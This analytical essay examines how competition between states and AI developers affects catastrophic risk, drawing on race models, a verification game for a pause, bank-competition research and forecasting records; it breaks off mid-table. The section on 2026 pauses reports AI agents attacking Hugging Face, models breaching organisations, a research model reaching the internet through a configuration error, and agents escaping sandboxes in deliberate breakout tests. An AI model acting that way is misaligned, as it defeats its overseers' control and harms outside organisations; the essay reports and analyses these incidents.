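*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Each state may learn more with time, and one that has fully mastered the technology can use it safely. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the states and is less than 1.

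A simplified calculation shows when the state that is behind will gamble. Suppose that it is almost certain to lose if it waits. Its best version has a chance p of ending the race in one period, and this includes a chance d of ending it in disaster. Waiting is worth −e and trying is worth −d − (1 − p)e, so trying is better if

pe > d

If the state catches up, it can get the same performance from a version that it understands better, with a lower chance of disaster d′. Two level states each have an even chance of winning if they wait, which is worth −e/2. Using the safer version is then better if

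pe > 2d′

The table uses p = 14 per cent, d = 11 per cent and d′ = 1 per cent.

| Enmity | While one state is behind | Once they are level | Safer situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | It waits | Both wait | No difference |
| 0.5 | It waits | Both use the safer version | One state behind |
| 0.9 | It gambles | Both use the safer version | Level |

A close race is therefore safer than an unequal one if enmity is high and the weaker state has a real chance of winning by cutting corners. If the weaker state is so far behind that even its best version would almost certainly fail, it gives up and the risk is low. The most dangerous rival in this model is behind but still capable. A Chinese project a few months behind an American one could fit that description, but only if its leaders regard losing as nearly as bad as a disaster.

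Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern with three states. At intermediate levels of enmity, having two leaders and one laggard can be safer than having three evenly matched states or one leader and two laggards. The number of states is the same in each case, so it can't determine the risk by itself.

### Why safer technology can fail to reduce risk

States may respond to a safer technology by using it more aggressively. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and everything depends on the chance that a state's most powerful version causes a disaster each time the state uses it:

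- Above about 20 per cent, neither state uses that version.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, they use it only if they are level.
- Below about 17 per cent, they use it at every stage.

An advance in safety research that cuts the chance from 21 to 16 per cent therefore leads both states to use a version they would otherwise have avoided, which raises the overall probability of disaster. A much larger improvement would lower it. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using their most powerful versions already, so a small improvement is more likely to help.

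This complicates the common argument that a national project could use its lead to make AI safer and then share what it learned. Sharing a partial solution with a cautious rival might persuade that rival to deploy. The example assumes that only safety concerns are holding the states back, and that they know the risks precisely. If a state underestimates the danger and would deploy anyway, sharing the research helps.

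### What states know about each other

A national project would probably be more secretive than a company that sells its models. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to develop a dangerous technology, and argue that the effect of secrecy depends on the size of the gap between the states.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities are secret** | Less risk, as with South Africa's nuclear programme | More risk, as in the American–Soviet missile race |
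| **Capabilities are public** | More risk, as in the space race | Less risk, as with most states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress in the missile race. In 1957 the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. But a state that can see it is hopelessly behind may not race.

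These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its four situations, and building missiles quickly isn't the same as building them carelessly. Still, the missile race suggests a danger in replacing companies with secret state projects. Outsiders can test a commercial model within days of its release. If both governments stopped releasing models, each would have to guess how far ahead the other was, and might speed up to catch a rival that wasn't ahead.

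Nationalisation could also increase enmity, because the loser of a race between hostile states may lose its security rather than the customers a firm would lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

### Are two great powers safer than several?

Scholars of international relations disagreed about a similar question during the Cold War. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two great powers are less likely to go to war than several. Each knows who its main opponent is, and neither can rely on someone else to respond. Both also depend mainly on their own strength, so the loss of an ally doesn't upset the balance between them.

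Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) that more powers make war less likely. Governments have limited attention, and a quarrel is unlikely to escalate until it takes up enough of that attention. If there are two powers, each can give the other all the attention it has for rivals, but if there are five, each can give any one rival only a quarter of it on average. An arms build-up by one of five powers is also only partly a threat to any particular rival, so each rival responds less strongly. Five powers also form ten pairs instead of one, which gives them more chances to find interests that cut across their quarrels.

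AI meets Waltz's first condition, since nearly all leading developers are in the United States and China and each government knows who its rival is. It doesn't fully meet the condition of self-reliance. Akimitsu finds that a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and that one country produces almost all gallium. Losing a partner could therefore greatly change the balance.

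Deutsch and Singer's argument about divided effort fits AI poorly, because a better AI model improves a state's position against every rival at once, whereas a tank on one border can't defend another. If five states were racing to build AI, an advance by any one of them would fully affect the other four. Their point about common interests fits better, because several AI powers might have more ways to trade and mediate.

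Both theories are about war, and a lasting peace between two powers wouldn't prevent either from causing an accident with its own AI.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI.

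The US government has also become more involved with American developers, though the leading ones remain separate companies. In a voluntary accord in September, the White House asked companies to accept audits. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026). The world is still in the first of the three arrangements, with many firms in two countries.

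### How long could two states keep a pause?

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines whether two states could agree to stop capability research and trust each other to comply. Under one proposal, Plan A from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only at sites under inspection.

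The answer depends on how long each side has to respond if the other cheats. A follower that is six months behind needs more than six months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it has less and less to copy as the gap closes. If its own research adds a constant amount a each month, copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, and the gap at the start is G, the follower catches up after

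T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

If copying closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month and at first provides 80 per cent of the follower's progress, a follower six months behind would take 12 months (T) to catch up with a leader that had stopped advancing.

Gan starts from a 12-month estimate of how long a secret programme would need to catch up, but that time shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because the two countries continue to install chips and a programme that starts later has more compute. It would need 8.6 months if it started after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within a year would work at the start of the pause but fail a year later, because the cheating country could already be ahead when inspectors found the programme.

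### What it costs to deter cheating

Gan then asks whether the benefits of monitoring outweigh its drawbacks. In the illustrative example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and isn't stopped. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheating country gets 1.0.

A country that complies gets a payoff of 2.5, while one that runs a secret programme gets 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it is not. A country therefore complies if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent. If inspectors would detect a secret programme an average of m times a month, and there are w months to respond, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains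 from cooperating, so m can be at most 0.056. Both limits can be met only if w is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, each country would get less than the 1.0 it could get by racing, so neither would agree to continue. Several changes to the terms or the rivals would move that date.

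| Change | Last month in which an agreement can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

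The last row is relevant to mergers. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up through its own research in 4.4 months. If the follower copies nothing, an agreement can start only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind with equal compute, 7.3 months with half the leader's compute, or 4.9 months with a quarter. A pause would be easier to enforce if an American merger widened the gap, but could become impossible if a Chinese merger narrowed it.

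The exact dates deserve little weight because the payoffs are invented, and the result changes sharply if they match the risks in Gan's own takeoff model. Racing is then so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart isn't believable until month 6.1, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, cooperation is worth less and the agreement fails almost at once. The claim that growing compute shortens the time to respond is more reliable because it doesn't depend on those payoffs.

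Deterrence also allows more risk than governments might accept. At the minimum level of monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, a government that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Limiting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require an m of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would accept. An agreement on these terms also depends on each government calculating as the model assumes. A government that overestimated its chances, or valued supremacy more than its rival realised, might cheat and win.

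The model leaves out other factors. Inspections can reveal military secrets, which may deter a government more than their expense does. But governments that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it. A government that cheats may also gain little from a temporary lead. In Gan's calibration, a follower that overtakes a paused leader still finishes second once the leader restarts, so cheating helps the follower only if it can use its lead before then.

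### One joint project

In a joint project, the foreign rival would become a partner instead of a competitor to be monitored. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, tentatively judges such a project feasible and desirable. In December 2024 Forethought leaned against a single Western project, but a joint project avoids the objection that a merger would provoke the foreign rival.

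The partners would still have to trust each other not to leave. A state that left with copies of the models would start out equal to its former partner, which resembles the case of equal rivals in Gan's model. In that model, cooperation between equals can last until month 12.4 of a pause if a state needs a 12-month head start to win, but it can't begin if six months is enough. Keeping the chips where no single member could seize them would make leaving less attractive. Concentrated power would be a greater problem than in a national project, since no rival would remain abroad. However, members that distrusted each other might prevent any one of them from taking control.

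States could also make a narrower bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022) study pacts modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and the nuclear powers shared civilian technology in return. In an AI version, the state that is behind would give up one dangerous technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. The closer that state is to catching up, the more it gives up by signing, because it has a better chance of winning.

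## How have developers behaved when the competition changed?

The effect of a new competitor on AI developers' behaviour is hard to isolate, because new competitors have arrived alongside new laws, better models and security incidents. A modeller, by contrast, can add a developer and hold everything else constant. There are also few cases to study, and the most useful are the arrival of Anthropic, the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 and Meta's return in April 2026.

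### Did Anthropic's arrival make others more careful?

Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021 hoping to create a *race to the top*, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which specified the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more capable models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In a post reviewing the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) claims that the policy encouraged both of these frameworks.

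The timing suggests that the policy mattered more than the extra competitor, since Anthropic had existed for more than two years before anyone published a framework. Governments were also pressing for frameworks. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Laws in some places now require them. OpenAI has a separate governance framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. A framework published today is therefore weak evidence of a race to the top.

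Amodei explains the race in terms of recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A developer with no rivals wouldn't face this pressure, because candidates would have no other developer to join, but one rival may be enough to create it. The pressure only applies to practices that candidates can see.

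The blogger thezvi quotes this account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more capable AI, which makes its rivals hurry too. thezvi adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following a demanding one. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports were right, developers published more about safety while at least one of them spent less time on testing. One would expect this if competition puts more pressure on testing time than on safety work that attracts customers and staff.

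### DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's return

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later, the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the competitor and said the company would "pull up some releases". On 31 January, OpenAI launched o3-mini, its first reasoning model that people could use for free.

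OpenAI had said in December 2024 that it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January, so the launch date is weak evidence that DeepSeek's R1 made it speed up. Three days after R1 came out, Altman announced that free users would get o3-mini. That is better evidence of a reaction, but the decision was about price, not safety. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. R1 may have contributed to that decision, although the two releases were more than six months apart.

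Meta returned to the leading group in April 2026 with Muse Spark, after Llama 4 disappointed many developers in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, but AI developers were already replacing each other at the top every few months, so the timing is poor evidence that OpenAI was responding to Meta.

Anthropic kept withholding its most capable model, Mythos, after Meta returned. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos from February to June. It quotes Amodei as saying that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". With a lead that long, Anthropic may have felt little pressure from Meta.

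Meta also kept Muse Spark's weights private, whereas other developers had been free to build on its Llama models. Meta's return therefore added a leading developer without giving trailing developers a new model to build on.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have written down how they might respond to a less careful competitor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced the new version that April, it explained what would happen if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". In that case, it wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

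- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. The conditions are substantial, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of them.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with three that depend on competitors.

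| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

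The first promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Neither promise to delay applies if a competitor is close and its safeguards are weak or unproven. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it added that this hadn't happened yet. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

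Both companies' rules become less strict as the number of competitors rises. Suppose each competitor independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system with weak safeguards, and everyone can tell when one does.

| Developers | Chance that OpenAI may relax its requirements | Chance that Anthropic must match its rivals' safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 19% | 81% |
| 5 | 34% | 66% |
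| 8 | 52% | 48% |

One careless developer is enough to change what both companies have promised, and a larger group of developers is more likely to include one. This supports the idea that more competitors make everyone less careful, but only to the extent that the companies' promises determine what they do.

Anthropic also gave reasons other than competitors for changing its policy. It wrote in its review that it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. A developer with no rivals would have faced that last problem too. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

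The new policy also lets Anthropic be more careful than it promises to be. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause "in any circumstances" it thought appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July, still included the appendix on competitors.

### Why did developers pause in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in the second half of 2026, although they were tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index in September.

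| When | Developer | What it held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training, for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
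| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authority in tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of pre-training for its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Reuters covered the cancelled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

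OpenAI's September training pause is the best documented case. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying some agents escaped and reached the live internet during these tests. Training resumed on 1 October.

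The number of rivals doesn't explain these pauses well. Between early June and mid-July, the number of developers scoring above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index rose from two to six. If extra rivals had been the main influence, one would expect fewer pauses afterwards, but there were more.

Incidents better explain the first four, because each followed an incident or a worrying test. This explanation also fits the simplest race model, in which both firms are careful if accidents would harm them enough. An incident can raise a developer's estimate of that harm while the number of competitors stays the same.

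The effect of liability is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents themselves, because a company whose AI breaks into another organisation may face lawsuits and lose customers even if nobody was in danger. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Regulation explains the disclosures better than the pauses, because California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but doesn't require them to stop training after one.

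The pauses were also short enough that a developer facing strong competition could accept them and still refuse to stop for a year. In Gan's model, an 11-day pause would reduce a developer's chance of beating one equal rival from 50 to 49.3 per cent, and a six-week delay would reduce it to 47.4 per cent.

Rivals may affect how long a pause lasts more than whether it begins. OpenAI restarted once it was satisfied with its own repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and by late October they hadn't verified its fixes. A developer with no close rival might have waited for outsiders to check its work, but no one can observe what OpenAI would have done without one.

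### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay to its next model is harder to explain as a response to an incident. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects including alignment. Amodei said the delay wasn't a response to any specific incident, though the company's earlier breaches could still have influenced its general standards.

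*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the CEO's call for guardrails. Echoing that call is a weaker response than also delaying training, so it doesn't settle whether one developer's restraint makes its rivals slow down.

The Tech Trenches article is sceptical of the delay. Anthropic's shares had started trading eleven days before the announcement, and the company had already told investors in October that it had postponed pre-training by more than a month. Nobody outside the company can check the original date or see when training begins. Anthropic also released two new models in November, so the delay didn't interrupt its current business. But the article accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

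Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can build its successor without human involvement. The two waits cover slightly different activities, but the legal one would be four to six times as long. This fits the prediction that developers will accept more delay under a common rule than alone.

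### An experiment on falling behind

Companies don't choose their competitors at random, so researchers have also studied simplified races with rules set by the researchers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people played an online game as companies developing a new technology. The researchers recruited 471 participants and analysed the choices of 338, after excluding people who, for example, failed the comprehension test, ran out of time or lost their partner.

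The game was a version of Han and colleagues' race, in which a safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player who was further ahead then won a prize of 100, but could lose all their earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had made the unsafe choice, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 per cent version, for example, a winner who had made the unsafe choice in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

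The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks also did not predict their choices. The results about rivals and falling behind came from exploratory analysis after these predictions had failed.

People responded most strongly to what their rival had just done. The table converts the estimates from the fullest analysis into probabilities for a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option.

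| Situation | Chance of choosing unsafe |
|---|---|
| Level with a rival, after both were safe | 50% |
| Level, after only the rival was unsafe | 65% |
| One step behind, after both were safe | 57% |

The paper's title is too strong, because the effect of falling behind is less certain than that of a rival's unsafe choice. The effect is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). It also seems to reverse after a player's own unsafe choice, when being one step behind would lower a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe again to about 46 per cent.

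The researchers also did not put players ahead or behind at random. A player fell behind by choosing the safe option more often than their rival, so their position partly reflected how careful they already were. The researchers treat the results as associations, not proof of cause and effect. Among the AI players Pham and colleagues tested, the link between rank and unsafe choices depended on the model and the personality its instructions described.

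The experiment varied players' positions and the size of the risk, but every race had two players, so it can't show whether a third competitor would make the others less careful. An unsafe choice by one player often led to an unsafe choice by the other, which suggests that a newcomer's behaviour matters. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment also doesn't test how people behave when a disaster would harm everyone.

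### More entrants in software contests

Evidence on the number of competitors has to come from outside AI. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems. The contests varied in the number of entrants and the type of problem. The researchers treated problems that drew on several fields of knowledge as more uncertain, because it was harder to know in advance which approach would work.

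They found that adding entrants had two opposing effects. Each entrant had less chance of winning and made less effort, but with more attempts, the best one was more likely to be exceptionally good. The loss of effort mattered more for routine problems, and the extra attempts mattered more for uncertain ones.

If ten entrants each have a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. With 20 entrants, the chance of at least one success rises to 81 per cent, even if the extra competition reduces each entrant's chance to 8 per cent.

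If AI research is similarly uncertain, extra developers could advance the frontier faster even if each works less hard. Forecasters should therefore estimate the frontier's speed and each developer's effort separately. In Gan's model, by contrast, extra rivals make each developer work harder on capability.

The contests are only loosely comparable to AI development. They usually had more entrants than there are leading AI developers, and a programmer who lost interest could try less hard, which would be much more expensive for an AI company that has spent billions on chips. The contests also measured the quality of solutions, so they don't show whether extra competitors made anyone take more dangerous shortcuts.

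### Why do studies of banks disagree?

Banks are a better comparison for safety because a bank can earn more by taking risks that may destroy it. Economists have studied for decades whether competition makes banks take more such risks.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, studied large American banking companies in the 1970s and 1980s, when governments were relaxing limits on competition. He estimated each bank's market power by comparing the market value of its assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought these banks were less likely to fail.

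Keeley's explanation is that a protected bank has future profits to lose, whose value economists call its *charter value*. Suppose a gamble adds $12 million to a bank's expected profit this year but has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the bank. If its charter is worth $200 million, the expected loss is $20 million, so the bank should refuse. If competition has reduced the charter's value to $50 million, the expected loss is only $5 million, so the gamble is worth taking.

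Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) reached the opposite conclusion in a theoretical paper, *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. They point out that a bank's borrowers also choose how much risk to take. Banks with few competitors charge more for loans, so borrowers choose riskier projects to cover the cost, and more of them default. More competition lowers interest rates, which makes the loans safer.

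Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined the two effects in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* In Boyd and De Nicoló's model, all loans succeed or fail together. But if only some fail, interest from the others helps to cover the losses, and competition reduces that interest. Suppose a bank pays 2 per cent for its funds, has no capital of its own and loses half of every loan that defaults. The default rates in the second column are assumptions.

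| Competition | Interest on loans | Average default rate | Default rate the bank can survive | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few banks | 20% | 14% | 26% | 1.8 times the average |
| Several | 10% | 5% | 13% | 2.7 times |
| Many | 4% | 3% | 3.7% | 1.2 times |

Martinez-Miera and Repullo find that a bank's risk of failure can fall at first as banks enter a market and then rise. When the number of banks grows from few to several, borrowers become much safer, so each bank's safety margin grows. As the number grows from several to many, the margin shrinks, because borrowers become only slightly safer while the bank loses most of its income from interest.

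The results differ mainly because the economists consider different ways competition affects risk. Keeley also measured market power rather than the number of banks, and the other two papers are theoretical. None of the three gives a safest number of competitors that one could apply to AI.

Keeley's argument about future profits carries over best. Gan's model includes something similar, the amount B that each developer keeps if there is no catastrophe. But Gan assumes that B stays the same when another developer enters. If four developers share what three had before, B falls by a quarter. Each developer would then need a 12.25 per cent cut in cumulative hazard before accepting a month's delay, instead of the 10.6 per cent it would need if B stayed the same. Entry would therefore make developers hurry more than the main version of Gan's model predicts.

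Boyd and De Nicoló's argument applies less well to AI. An AI developer's customers can also use its systems dangerously, but there is no obvious reason why higher prices would make them do so. Martinez-Miera and Repullo's argument applies to accidents that a developer can survive, since profits can pay for compensation, better security and longer testing, but profits can't make up for a catastrophe that destroys the company and everyone else.

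Deposit insurance makes the problem worse in banking, because insured depositors have little reason to move their money when a bank takes more risk. An AI developer is in a similar position if other people suffer most of the harm from its accidents. Making developers pay for more of that harm could make them more careful even if the number of competitors stayed the same, provided they could afford to pay.

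## How is a forecast put together from these parts?

No study has changed the number of AI developers while holding everything else constant. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how many leading developers there will be, estimate how that many would behave, and combine the two. One way to do this has six steps.

1. Choose a date, and decide how close to the frontier a developer must be to count as leading.
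2. Give a probability to each possible number of leading developers on that date.
3. Say what would bring each number about, such as an exit, a merger or a newcomer.
4. Describe how the developers would behave at each number, including how likely they would be to adopt a common rule.
5. Adjust for the size of the leads, for how well developers can monitor each other, and for what governments do.
6. Write down in advance which observations would change the forecast.

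If the forecast is about the risk of catastrophe, a short sum joins the estimates. For each number of developers, let p be its probability, c the chance of a common rule, R the risk under that rule and r the risk if they race. The total risk is the sum, over all the possible numbers, of

p × (c × R + (1 − c) × r)

The definition of a leading developer chosen in the first step has to let the number of leading developers change. The forecasting company FutureSearch, in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, counts a developer as having a frontier model if the model is in the top five on a recognised index. Developers that release nothing can qualify through reporting and expert assessment. This definition works for predicting who will lead, but the number of developers with a top-five model can never rise above five. With a fixed compute threshold, the count can grow large without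 showing how many developers will be close to the best one. For example, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10²⁵.

### Did earlier predictions get the leaders right?

Investors and start-ups have been predicting consolidation since 2023.

| Prediction | Developers it named | Position in 2026 |
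|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI's *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo*, 2023 | OpenAI and a very few other American firms, later joined by Mistral | Few leaders, but two of the seven are Chinese and Mistral isn't one of them |
| Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2025*, December 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | All five among the seven, but Moonshot AI and Z AI missing from the list |
| Gil, in *AI Market Clarity*, 2025 | The same five, plus Microsoft and Mistral | Five of the seven named correctly |

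The French start-up Mistral wrote its memo to attract investors. It said that "an oligopoly is shaping up", because training needed thousands of powerful machines and few people had the experience to do it. It also expected to offer the best technology within four years. Mistral had an interest in making both claims, since they supported its case for investing before the market closed. The first has held up much better than the second, although the four years don't end until 2027.

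Sequoia Capital called its five companies "finalists" because they had roughly matched GPT-4. The same five are the only American developers in Epoch AI's compute estimates for the end of 2025, so the list was an excellent forecast of who could pay. It was a weaker forecast of capability, since only four of the six developers above 50 points in the July 2026 ranking were finalists.

By mid-2025 Sequoia Capital was giving a different account. Its *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* described a new cohort, including Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek, that claimed to compete on talent instead of compute. None of those three reached the leading group, though other newcomers did. According to FutureSearch, Thinking Machines' first model entered the Artificial Analysis index in thirteenth place.

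The investor Elad Gil thought new core developers were unlikely to emerge because of the capital they would need. He noted the Chinese open models, including Moonshot's Kimi, but left them for a separate post. Leaving them out is an easy mistake when a forecaster's main evidence is American fundraising.

Predicting which developer will lead has been much harder than predicting which will be in the leading group. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead at the end of March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 sixteen days later. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that in December 2025, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave Google a 74 per cent chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65 per cent chance for the end of June. By late April, they gave Anthropic a 90 per cent chance and OpenAI a 10 per cent chance for the end of that month,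 according to prices copied in Orrery's *Will OpenAI be acquired before 2027?*. Anthropic and OpenAI then held the top two places in July and September.

Even a good description of the present can go out of date quickly. The Second Thoughts blog post *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) judged in the second quarter of 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were in the lead, which is still true. It also saw no obvious reason to expect a cutting-edge general model from Meta, and considered Chinese developers too far behind to play a central role. But in July the Chinese developer Moonshot was three points from the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and in September Meta was third.

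### What do forecasting platforms say?

In May 2023, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred opened the question *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast public questions. An early median was 5.2, from 27 forecasters. In November 2025, the median was 6, from 67 forecasters, with a range of 4.6 to 8.1.

Forecasters also had to guess which firms would join the leading developers. A related question on the prediction market Manifold listed the frontier labs as of April 2023 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It listed Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face among those that would qualify with about ten times more training compute. Of these four, only Meta is a leading developer in 2026. The Metaculus community did better on China, giving an 83 per cent chance of "yes" to *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China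 before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which resolved as "yes" in May 2024.

Several questions about later dates bear on the number of leaders or on what they will do together.

| Question | Source and date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
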